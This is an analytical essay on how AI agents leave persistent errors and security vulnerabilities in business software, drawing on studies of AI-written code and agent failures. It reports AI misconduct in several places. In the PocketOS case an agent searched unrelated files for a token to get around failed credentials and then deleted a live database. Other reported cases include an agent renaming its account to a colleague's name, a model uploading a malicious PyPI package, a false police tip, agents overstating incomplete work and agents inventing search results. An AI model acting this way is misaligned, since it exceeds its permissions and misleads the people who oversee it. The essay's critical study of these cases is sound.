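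Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from the same research team, calls the benchmark a stress test. Nobody checked the documents between edits, and the team says commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the clarification doesn't measure how much they help. The models in the main experiment also had no tools, so they were not agents in the full sense. When the researchers gave four GPT models basic tools for handling files and running code, scores fell by a further six points on average, though a better harness might well have raised them.

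Results varied greatly by domain. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains. Earnings statements were among the harder documents, which is a concern for finance departments.

Newer models did much better. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o and lost about a third as much. If losses kept shrinking at that rate, a model from December 2026 would lose about 15%. This is an extrapolation, because there seem to be no published scores for models from autumn 2026.

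### Errors that agents overlook

An error does less harm if the agent notices it in time. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 95 runs in which teams of agents had failed, mostly at answering research questions, and traced each failure to the earliest fault that led to it. In the 88 runs where they could measure the fault's position in steps, it occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In 42% of all 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision made despite adequate information. In 26%, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed.

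In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence before the failure that contradicted the error. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the error, so they returned to the same loop.

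The researchers studied only failed runs, so the 88% describes how failures happen and doesn't measure how often agents overlook evidence in general. Suppose that agents meet contradicting evidence in 300 of 1,000 runs, correct themselves in 240 and fail in the other 60. A study of only the failures would miss the 240 successful corrections. Even some of the failed runs contained errors that the agents had repaired before a different one caused the failure.

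A separate instance of Claude also did the annotation. It read each run to the end, so hindsight may have made the contradicting evidence look more obvious than it was. The researchers have not yet had people annotate the same records, but 88 of the runs had earlier human labels for the decisive mistake, which allow a partial check. Claude's starting point was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs.

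Some of the failures instead began when a content filter crashed the coordinating agent. This happened in 26 of the 58 runs in one group that supplied part of the researchers' sample. In nearly all 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

A user may still catch an error that the agent misses, but has less reason to look for one if the agent says the work is complete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested for such false claims in large document reviews. In one, agents had to turn a software team's 519 documents into a planning brief that covered the main risks, including a leak of customer data and a backup job that reported success while failing. Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable, two Anthropic models, left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of those (about 68%) their closing message explicitly overstated what they had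 done.

### How an error outlives its task

An error in the agent's working text disappears when the task ends, unless the agent has written it to a file. A wrong amount in an expense report stays there until someone corrects it, and anyone who copies figures from the report may copy the mistake. Errors in code that an agent commits to a shared project persist in the same way.

An agent's saved notes can carry an error into later tasks, as when the agent wrongly recorded that the supplier billed in dollars. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong note can pass an ordinary integrity check, which confirms only that a stored item hasn't changed since it was saved. In 74 of their 95 failed runs, agents kept and reused information that was already wrong. Those cases happened within single tasks, but a note that loads in every session can keep an error in use for months.

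Handoffs between agents can also introduce errors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a summary that a company wants to send to a vendor. A reviewing agent correctly finds that the summary can't be sent without security approval. The handoff note still lists the approval, but as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

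The researchers tested such handoffs in 1,296 trials, all of which began with a correct review. When the note kept the requirement unchanged, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When the note deferred responsibility for the problem, the requirement was no longer binding in 77% of trials, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 61%. In another experiment, restoring the full requirement to damaged notes cut forbidden actions from 85% to zero.

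The trials show that a later agent can go wrong even when an earlier one found the problem and the handoff note still mentions it. The rates don't measure how often handoffs fail in real offices, because the companies and files were invented and the researchers chose conditions that were likely to weaken the requirement. The acting agent couldn't see the original policy, and its instructions let it proceed if it saw only a caveat.

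Misleading notes can also go unnoticed when the outcome is good. When Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell to less than 2%, but the notes were as misleading as before. Any agent that later relied on them without the same instruction could still take a forbidden action.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The runs were also relatively easy cases, because none of them changed a system that other people used.

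Restoring the agent to an earlier state can add a new error. If it has entered forty claims in the accounting system since then, the claims stay there, but the agent no longer has a record of them and may enter them again. Conventional software avoids this by giving each request an identifier, so that the service can ignore a repeat. But an agent's model writes the request again, possibly in different words, and the service may treat it as new. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents could repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. Other changes also remain after a restoration, such as a new folder permission or, in one recorded run, a user account the agent had renamed.

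### Whether better agents will solve the problem

Agents are improving quickly, so evidence from early 2026 may already be out of date. METR mainly measures progress by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when an agent can complete it half the time. By May 2026 the best models were approaching the limits of METR's tests, which it considered unreliable above 16 hours. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

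This is rapid progress, but a business wouldn't accept an expense report that is right half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. The simple model can estimate it roughly. If errors occur at a constant rate and the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a full working day in a little over a year. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, so premise 2 could become much weaker within a few years.

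That depends on whether the gains extend to ordinary office work. Models have improved most on tasks where software can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that they did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

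Agents also succeed less often in real work than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

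Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks the researchers chose to delegate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening, at least if one requires 80% success.

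Premise 2 is therefore weakest for code with good automatic tests and strongest for documents and settings that no program checks. An automatic test can confirm that the totals in an expense report are correct, but few finance departments have a test that detects when too many people have access to a folder.

The total number of errors will also rise unless error rates fall fast enough to offset the growth in work. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. Between March and October, the failure rate on two- to four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%, a relative drop of about 30%. If unnoticed errors became 30% rarer while the work grew elevenfold, their number would still rise nearly eightfold. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI uses agents far more heavily than most businesses do, and when a researcher has to step in and finish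 a task, the failure has been noticed.

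## When an AI-made error becomes a vulnerability

An open folder harms the finance department only if somebody misuses it. Attackers can almost certainly use some of the errors agents leave behind (premise 3), but how much this matters depends on which kinds of error they can use and how common those are.

### Three conditions

Several definitions in NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* describe a weakness in a system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, uses a narrower definition. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a weakness counts only if it is in a product and someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

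An agent's error becomes a vulnerability only if it persists in code, settings or records after the task, an attacker can reach it, and using it breaks one of those security properties. Most errors fail at least one of these conditions. If an agent opens the finance folder to everyone and closes it again a second later, nothing is left to attack. A badly written script on a computer with no network connection persists, but an outsider can't reach it. A mistyped amount gives an attacker no new power, even if it is never corrected.

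The two organisations treat accidents differently. NIST's definition of *threat source* covers both deliberate attacks and situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability. The argument about agents concerns breaches, so it requires an attacker.

NIST and the CVE Program also differ over settings. The CVE Program says its members should not count well-documented or commonly understood changes by an authorised user to a product's settings as vulnerabilities. The clerk's agent had permission to open the finance folder to the whole company, so the new setting would get no CVE number, although it fits NIST's definition. Counts of published vulnerabilities are therefore a poor guide to the wrong settings that agents leave inside businesses.

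### Insecure code

Programming mistakes are the easiest of these errors to measure, because researchers can inspect public code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 changes that AI coding assistants had made to public software projects. They checked each file before and after the change using static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. About 1.7% of the changes introduced at least one security issue, and security issues made up 4.7% of all the problems they found.

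Many of those issues probably don't meet all three conditions. The most common, with 8,677 instances, was a pattern that can allow path traversal. Suppose a program takes a file name from its user and adds it to the address of a receipts folder. In a file address, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a user who enters `../payroll/may.xlsx` could get the payroll file. The program is vulnerable if an outsider can choose the file name, but not if the program always supplies it. A tool that matches patterns can't always tell where the name comes from. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 findings of all types by hand, they judged 85 of them genuine, but an attacker may not be able to reach even a genuine issue.

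In older laboratory work, Pearce and colleagues found critical vulnerabilities in about 40% of the AI-generated code they tested in security-sensitive contexts. The gap between 40% and 1.7% is probably due largely to the choice of tasks, since most changes to a program don't involve passwords, file paths or database queries. An agent that builds a login page is therefore much riskier than one that adjusts the colours of a chart.

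### Permissions and secrets

An agent can create a vulnerability without writing any code. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent wrongly changed the permissions on every file, but this happened in a test environment, where no outsider could benefit. In a business, a permission that gives too many people access easily meets the second condition, because an attacker needs no technical skill, only an account that the permission covers.

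An exposed secret is a password, key or token in a place where the wrong people or programs can read it. Agents often come across secrets and may print them, as two of the three coding agents did in Li and colleagues' tests. Showing a key to its owner does no harm by itself, but the text may also end up in a saved session, a log or a script that the agent adds to a shared project. Anyone who reads it there may be able to use the key from another computer. The owner then has to cancel the key and create a new one. Deleting the line from the script isn't enough, because shared projects normally keep earlier versions of every file.

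### Invented package names

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made code that other people publish in registries such as PyPI, the main public registry for the Python programming language. An AI model may write an instruction to install a package that has never existed. Normally the installation fails and someone corrects the name. But anyone can publish to a public registry under an unused name, so an attacker who learns of the invented name can register it and upload hostile code. The next installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs with the permissions of the person or agent that installed it.

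Models sometimes write code that refers to names that don't exist. Liu and colleagues counted 23,856 uses of undefined variables or references. In Intel's librealsense project, for example, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant and never defined the constant. A mistake like that makes a program crash, but an attacker can't exploit it because an outsider has no way to supply the missing definition. If the model invents a package name, however, an attacker can publish a package under that name in the registry.

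Current models can also do the attacker's part, which is to publish the malicious package. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security evaluation. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Nothing in the article suggests that the package used a name another model had invented.

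Neither the undefined references nor the PyPI incident shows how often agents invent package names. How often they repeat the same invented name matters at least as much. A name that thousands of agents produce every month could give an attacker access to many companies at once, whereas one that a single agent produces once is almost useless.

### Wrong identity records

Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It then sent a different colleague the question, still addressed to Alex, and waited. The run ended 81 turns later, with the account still under Turner's name.

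The false name was a flaw because it persisted, but it wouldn't let an attacker in. A thief who stole the administrator's password could rename the account anyway, so the agent's mistake would save them only one step. The greater danger is that other people would trust the name, which could make a breach worse or harder to investigate. Someone might send a confidential contract to the wrong account, or an investigator might read the chat log and blame Turner for the administrator's actions.

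If an agent uses an employee's credential, the service will usually record the agent's actions under the employee's name. If the log has no other identifying details, investigators can't use it to tell whether an action was taken by the employee, the agent, or a thief with the same credential.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental firms then couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

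The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials didn't match. It looked for another way to proceed and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway, the company that hosted the database, a command to delete a storage volume. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports that the agent later admitted it had guessed instead of checking.

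Early reports said that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that, according to Railway, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface, and Railway later recovered the database. Tom's Hardware describes the data as restored, apparently in full.

The deletion was a failure of availability with no attacker involved. It created no new opening for one, so it was not itself a vulnerability. The token was a vulnerability, even before the agent started work. It remained in a file, and anyone who could read that file could use the token to destroy the company's main asset. An attacker would first have needed access to the developer's files, but ordinary malware on that machine could have provided it. The agent triggered the vulnerability by accident under NIST's broader definition, but under the narrower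 definition that the argument depends on, no attacker had exploited it yet.

The sources disagree about why the token was so powerful. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway offered no way to limit such tokens. Abdelwahab says that narrower types existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest path gave the token access to the whole account. Railway has an interest in this version, although it also reflects poorly on the company. In both accounts, the token could do far more than manage domains.

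Neither account says that an agent created the token, so PocketOS is poor evidence for premise 3, which is about openings that agents make. It is strong evidence for premise 1 because it shows what an agent can do with access its task doesn't need. The case mainly shows how much damage can follow when an agent finds an existing opening, though people sometimes cite it as proof of the whole argument.

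### The false police tip

In July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model claimed to remember someone matching the description near the place named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

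CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the agent sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They then found it in the website's tip records, where it was marked as spam and had never gone to investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

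The agent's false tip was a flaw, because it stayed on record for more than two months before anyone at the police department knew about it. It was not a vulnerability, because it did not give anyone access to the police systems or control over their data. Anyone could already send a false tip through the same form, and the agent's tip did not make that easier.

The error still mattered. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have wasted time on a witness who didn't exist or suspected an innocent person.

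The same kind of mistake would be more dangerous in a system whose records people use without checking. If an agent entered a wrong email address for a supplier in a firm's accounting system, and nobody had registered that address, a stranger could register it and might then receive the firm's orders or ask it to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The accounts department may assume its supplier list has already been checked, unlike the claims sent to a police tip line, which someone still has to check.

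### Harmless flaws that later become dangerous

A flaw can meet the first condition for years before it meets the other two. One definition of *weakness* in NIST's glossary fits such a flaw: a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities.

Liu and colleagues found an example in hysteria2, a public software project. GitHub Copilot had written code that stopped a background service by passing a line of text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell can treat a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. The text in hysteria2 was fixed, so nobody could add a semicolon to it, and the researchers say the code was not necessarily exploitable as it stood.

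Suppose a later version lets users type the name of the service they want to stop. A hostile user could enter a name, a semicolon and a command that copies the password file, and the shell would run both commands. The person or agent that added the text box might see nothing suspicious, because the dangerous line is elsewhere in the code and hasn't changed. In the real project, a developer removed the shell call with Copilot's help before anything like this happened.

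The second example, from Microsoft's data-formulator, was closer to being a working vulnerability. Copilot added a function that built a database query by inserting a table name supplied by the user. Because the query is text written in a language called SQL, a user who adds more SQL after the table name may be able to change what the query does, an attack called SQL injection. The user's input already reached the query, and the danger depended on who the user was. An analyst running the program alone on a laptop would have little reason to attack it. If a company ran it on a server for all its staff, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password might be able to read confidential tables. The unsafe query stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

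Moving a program from a laptop to a server can therefore turn a flaw into a vulnerability without any change to the code. A setting can also become riskier without being changed. For example, a folder open to everyone in the company becomes more exposed when the company gives accounts to outside contractors.

The exposure window should be measured from when the flaw becomes a vulnerability, which may be long after the agent made the error. A careful review on the day the agent wrote the hysteria2 code could have correctly concluded that no attacker could exploit the flaw. A business that keeps no record of such flaws will have to find them again each time it connects two systems or gives a new group of people access.

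### How minor flaws combine

The PocketOS deletion depended on several weaknesses at once. The token was in a file where the agent could find it, and it had authority over the whole account. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although the company's website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Limiting the token to managing domains, or keeping it in a secure store out of the agent's reach, would have protected the database.

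Flaws that look unrelated to security can also contribute to vulnerabilities. The most common finding overall in Liu and colleagues' data was code that catches every possible error in the same way. In ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote a block that tried to load a file and, if anything went wrong, continued without reporting the error. The researchers classify this as a code smell, a problem that makes software harder to maintain, and in ArchiveBox it was only a maintenance problem.

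But the same passage could be dangerous in a program that loads a list of people who must not see the payroll. If a second minor flaw let an outsider damage the list without reading anything confidential, the program would fail to load it, ignore the error and exclude nobody. Either flaw alone would be a nuisance, but together they would expose everyone's salary. Nearly nine in ten of the problems that Liu and colleagues found were code smells. Most of these will never help an attacker, but some might.

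The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of flaws. Thirty flaws make 435 pairs, and sixty make 1,770. If, hypothetically, one pair in a thousand gave an attacker a way in, thirty flaws would produce 0.4 such pairs on average and sixty would produce 1.8, roughly four times as many. Most flaws in a real company are in unrelated systems, which makes them less likely to combine. But an agent with broad access can leave flaws in the mailbox, the accounting system and the shared drive during a single task, and those systems are often connected.

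Official vulnerability counts can understate the number of underlying mistakes. The CVE Program tells its members to treat two conditions as a single vulnerability if one matters only when the other is present. This is sensible for identifying what to repair, since removing either condition may remove the vulnerability. But a single database entry can then represent two separate mistakes, perhaps made by different agents in different months.

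### Whether these are ordinary human mistakes

People wrote unsafe shell calls and database queries long before AI agents existed. They also left passwords in files, shared folders with whole companies and forgot to restrict access afterward. Someone could reasonably object that agents have added nothing new, and that a firm should fix its bad permissions and stop worrying about who created them.

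Much of this is right. The three conditions apply equally to a person's mistake, and an attacker can exploit either kind. There is also no good evidence that agents leave more vulnerabilities than people for the same amount of work. Liu and colleagues analysed only changes by AI assistants, so they have no human rate to compare with their 1.7%, and a careless programmer's rate might be higher.

The strongest reply is that even a lower error rate may leave more unnoticed mistakes when code grows much faster than people can check it. Liu and colleagues point to a compiler project in Anthropic's public repositories, where Claude made 3,957 changes and added nearly 500,000 lines of code within a few weeks. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 2,500 hours to read it all, or more than a year of full-time work. Few businesses have a project like this one. Liu and colleagues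 also cite research in which developers trusted AI-generated code too much and accepted it without proper checks.

Abdelwahab argues that agents also behave differently from people when something goes wrong. A person usually knows that the live system matters more than the test copy, and tends to stop and ask for help after a serious mistake. An agent may misjudge the importance of what it is about to delete and then keep going. This fits what happened at PocketOS, where the agent's login failed and it searched unrelated files for another credential, which a developer probably would not have done. However, people have also deleted live databases by accident, and Abdelwahab's argument reflects the impression of one company, whose own API had just carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

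Repetition is probably the most important difference between human and AI-made errors. Programmers have different habits, even though they copy from the same websites and textbooks, but many firms may use the same model. METR's results for a GPT-5 agent suggest that a model can fail very consistently. Liu and colleagues found broadly the same mix of problems in all five assistants they studied, but they didn't test whether one model wrote the same vulnerable line for many customers. If models do this, it would help defenders as well as attackers, because a firm that recognises the mistake in one program can search for the same pattern in the rest.

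## Whether AI-made flaws accumulate in software

Premise 4 is that flaws enter business systems faster than people remove them. Software is the best place to test this because public projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can see when a flaw appeared and whether it is still there.

### A simple model of open flaws

The average number of open flaws equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by their average lifetime, a relationship known in queueing theory as Little's law. If 20 flaws a month enter a firm's systems and each lasts three months, about 60 are open at any time. If agents double the firm's output and the flaws double with it, the number rises to 120. Halving the average lifetime to six weeks brings it back to 60.

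If every open flaw has the same chance of removal on any given day, the number of open flaws at the firm rises to about 98 three months after the doubling and then levels off near 120. Premise 4 is strictly true only during this rise, but the firm still ends up with twice as many open flaws as before.

The number of open flaws levels off only if people close more of them as the backlog grows. Suppose instead that the firm's staff can close at most 25 a month. They can keep up with 20 new flaws a month, but if 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 15 every month. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on whether the firm's capacity to review and repair code grows with the output.

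### Flaws that AI assistants added and removed

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They studied 302,579 AI-written code changes, or commits, from 6,299 public repositories. They attributed an issue to a commit only if the issue was new and on a line the commit had changed. Their detectors found 22,687 security issues in 5,142 commits, or more than four per affected commit.

AI commits also fixed existing issues. By the detectors' count, they fixed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed, leaving these projects somewhat less secure.

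The ratio of 1.5 covers only AI commits, so it doesn't directly support premise 4. People also commit to these projects, and their commits may remove more issues than they add. The ratio also excludes commits that only deleted code, which can remove issues but can't add any. Programs tend to collect issues as they grow, whoever writes them, so the ratio for human programmers might be above one too.

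Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) remained. The survival rate hardly varied with age, at 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers removed a steady fraction every month, a much smaller share of the older issues would remain. A plausible explanation is that most issues disappear quickly and the rest stay for a long time, although the older issues also came from earlier tools and partly different projects.

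Even if most flaws are fixed quickly, the few that last can make up most of those open at any time. Suppose 20 flaws appear each month, of which 16 last a week and 4 last two years. After two years, about 100 flaws are open at any time, and 96 of them are long-lived. A firm that measures only how quickly it fixes the typical flaw would get a figure of one week and miss this backlog.

Individual cases suggest which flaws last. In ArchiveBox, a block of code that silently ignored errors lasted only hours before someone fixed it. The maintainer of firecrawl took 42 days to fix an undefined variable that made the program crash. In December 2024, the coding agent Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, so the program could wait forever if the other server stopped responding. That request was still there when the researchers looked. It normally causes no trouble, so nobody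 has much reason to notice it.

The survival figure has serious limits as evidence about security. It covers all types of issue, most of them code smells. If security issues survived at the same rate, about 5,150 of the 22,687 would remain, but the researchers don't report a separate rate for them. A detector can also flag harmless code, such as the shell call in hysteria2. Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that their method had judged survival correctly in about 85% of cases. The method also counted an issue as gone if someone had deleted or entirely rewritten the file.

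The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Much of this growth reflects the spread of AI assistants, since almost half of the commits were less than three months old. The count also omits the issues that people would have introduced if they had written the same code, so it shows that AI-made flaws are becoming more numerous in these projects but not whether the projects have more flaws in total.

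### Comparisons with code that people wrote

Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) measured the size of this problem in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They combined several methods and identified 850,157 commits made with Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. The common shortcut of searching for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

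When researchers mislabel AI-written code as human, they underestimate the difference in flaw rates between the two. Suppose AI code has 1.5 times as many flaws per line as human code, and AI wrote 30% of the code that a researcher labels human. The "human" code then has 1.15 times the true human flaw rate, so the researcher measures a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 1.5.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared contributions by agents and people in 182 public projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Per line of source code, the agents' contributions had 14% more security findings than people's and 51% more high-severity findings. They also brought in 10% more known vulnerabilities through dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on), measured per line of the files that list those packages.

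Xia and Miller also tracked each line after it entered the project. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The difference in security fixes is much less certain. The estimated rate was 20% higher for agents' lines, but the data are compatible with anything from 18% lower to 75% higher. Xia and Miller found more suspicious code from agents, but no clear evidence that developers later had to fix more security flaws in it.

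Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found nearly the opposite. The study compared pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging them into a project. The pull requests came from five commercial agents and from people working in some of the same repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. At least one suspicious security pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Agents also wrote passwords or keys directly into the code less often, in 0.9% of their pull requests compared with 2.2% of people's.

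Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Kraishan's main figures count pull requests, and per line of code the gap between agents and people was negligible. Kraishan's agents were also older, and more than half of their pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, which had one of the lowest flaw rates. Claude Code's rate was much higher, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was several times as large as the others'. Khosravani and Mockus found that a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects where Claude Code can be identified from commits. They also found that agents tend to appear in pull requests when they build features and in commits when they do maintenance. Kraishan used pull requests and Xia and Miller used commits, so the two studies may have measured different agents doing different kinds of work.

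The detectors are also fragile. Kraishan looked for eight kinds of weakness by searching for text patterns. The path traversal detector overcounted roughly 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it, because an early version also matched ordinary references between files.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is a laboratory comparison that holds the task constant. The researchers collected 787,562 functions (short units of a program) from public projects, gave each function's written description to three AI models, and scanned the original and the three AI versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding, calculated from the paper's counts.

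| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, every model did worse than people, though Qwen's margin in Python was tiny. In C, human-written code had the most high-severity findings, with 13,565 compared to 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Many of these were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Qwen's figure for C is low partly because about 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed, so the scanner couldn't find flaws in them.

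This comparison is probably unfair to AI in two ways. The human functions came from real projects, where reviewers and later maintainers had a chance to improve them, while the models' versions were first drafts. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. For Python and Java, the OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered early ChatGPT. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and about a third of its answers had security findings. But they deliberately chose tasks that tend to produce flawed code, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary work.

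Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, looked at real vulnerabilities instead of suspicious patterns. They collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries and estimated that people had introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that AI code is safer, because the percentage depends partly on how much of the code people wrote. If people had written 90% of the code and introduced 76% of the vulnerabilities, AI code would be nearly three times as likely as human code to contain one.

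The estimate also depends on a detector that predicts from the code itself whether AI wrote it. In a test on equal amounts of human and AI code, the detector was right 72% of the time, and its error figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human files. It could therefore attribute a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI even if people had introduced every one. The human examples in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly be distinguishing old code from new. The paper also contradicts itself about repair. It concludes in one place that AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it fixed in every language, and in another that AI consistently fixed more than it introduced. These problems make the study weak evidence for either side.

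The comparisons from real projects are the most relevant to businesses, and their results range from agents' code being slightly cleaner than people's to serious findings being about 50% more common in it. Either way, the amount of code probably matters more than the rate of flaws per line. If a firm's output triples, flaws per line must fall by two-thirds to keep the number of new flaws the same.

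### More code and thinner review

Output on that scale is realistic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level.

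The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly. The researchers also found that in the two weeks after merging AI code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair because a large amount of broken code would have been hard to miss.

A revert rate doesn't measure security. Developers revert a change when they notice it has broken something, and a security flaw usually breaks nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise observed that errors wrongly granting access may go unnoticed in normal use. Even when someone finds a vulnerability, they may fix the faulty line in a new change and keep the rest, which doesn't count as a revert.

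In the model of open flaws, a revert is one way to remove a flaw. A low revert rate could mean that few flaws entered, or that many entered and nobody noticed. If reviewers became less attentive, the revert rate might fall while the number of open flaws rose. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss defects and incidents, and that rising volume dilutes the revert rate.

Reviewers at this company had less time for each pull request because the number of people reviewing code grew 1.5-fold while the number of pull requests tripled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, automated AI review expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

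Suppose, for illustration, that the company had started with 20 new flaws a month and 60 open ones. If each pull request carried as many flaws as before, 62 would now arrive every month. To keep the total at 60, staff would have to remove each flaw in about one month instead of three. If they still took three months, the automated reviewers would have to catch about two-thirds of the new flaws before they entered the software. The reviewers may well catch that many, but the study didn't measure this. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each one could contain more flaws than before.

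The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit developers' spending on it, so few businesses will have seen changes this large. The decline in review is more widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than others, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on AI pull requests and 46% on the rest.

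Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments partly because automated tools now deal with the obvious problems first. He and colleagues also found that people were about as likely to review an AI pull request as another one by the same developer in the same month. Review may therefore be getting less thorough for all code, including code that people wrote.

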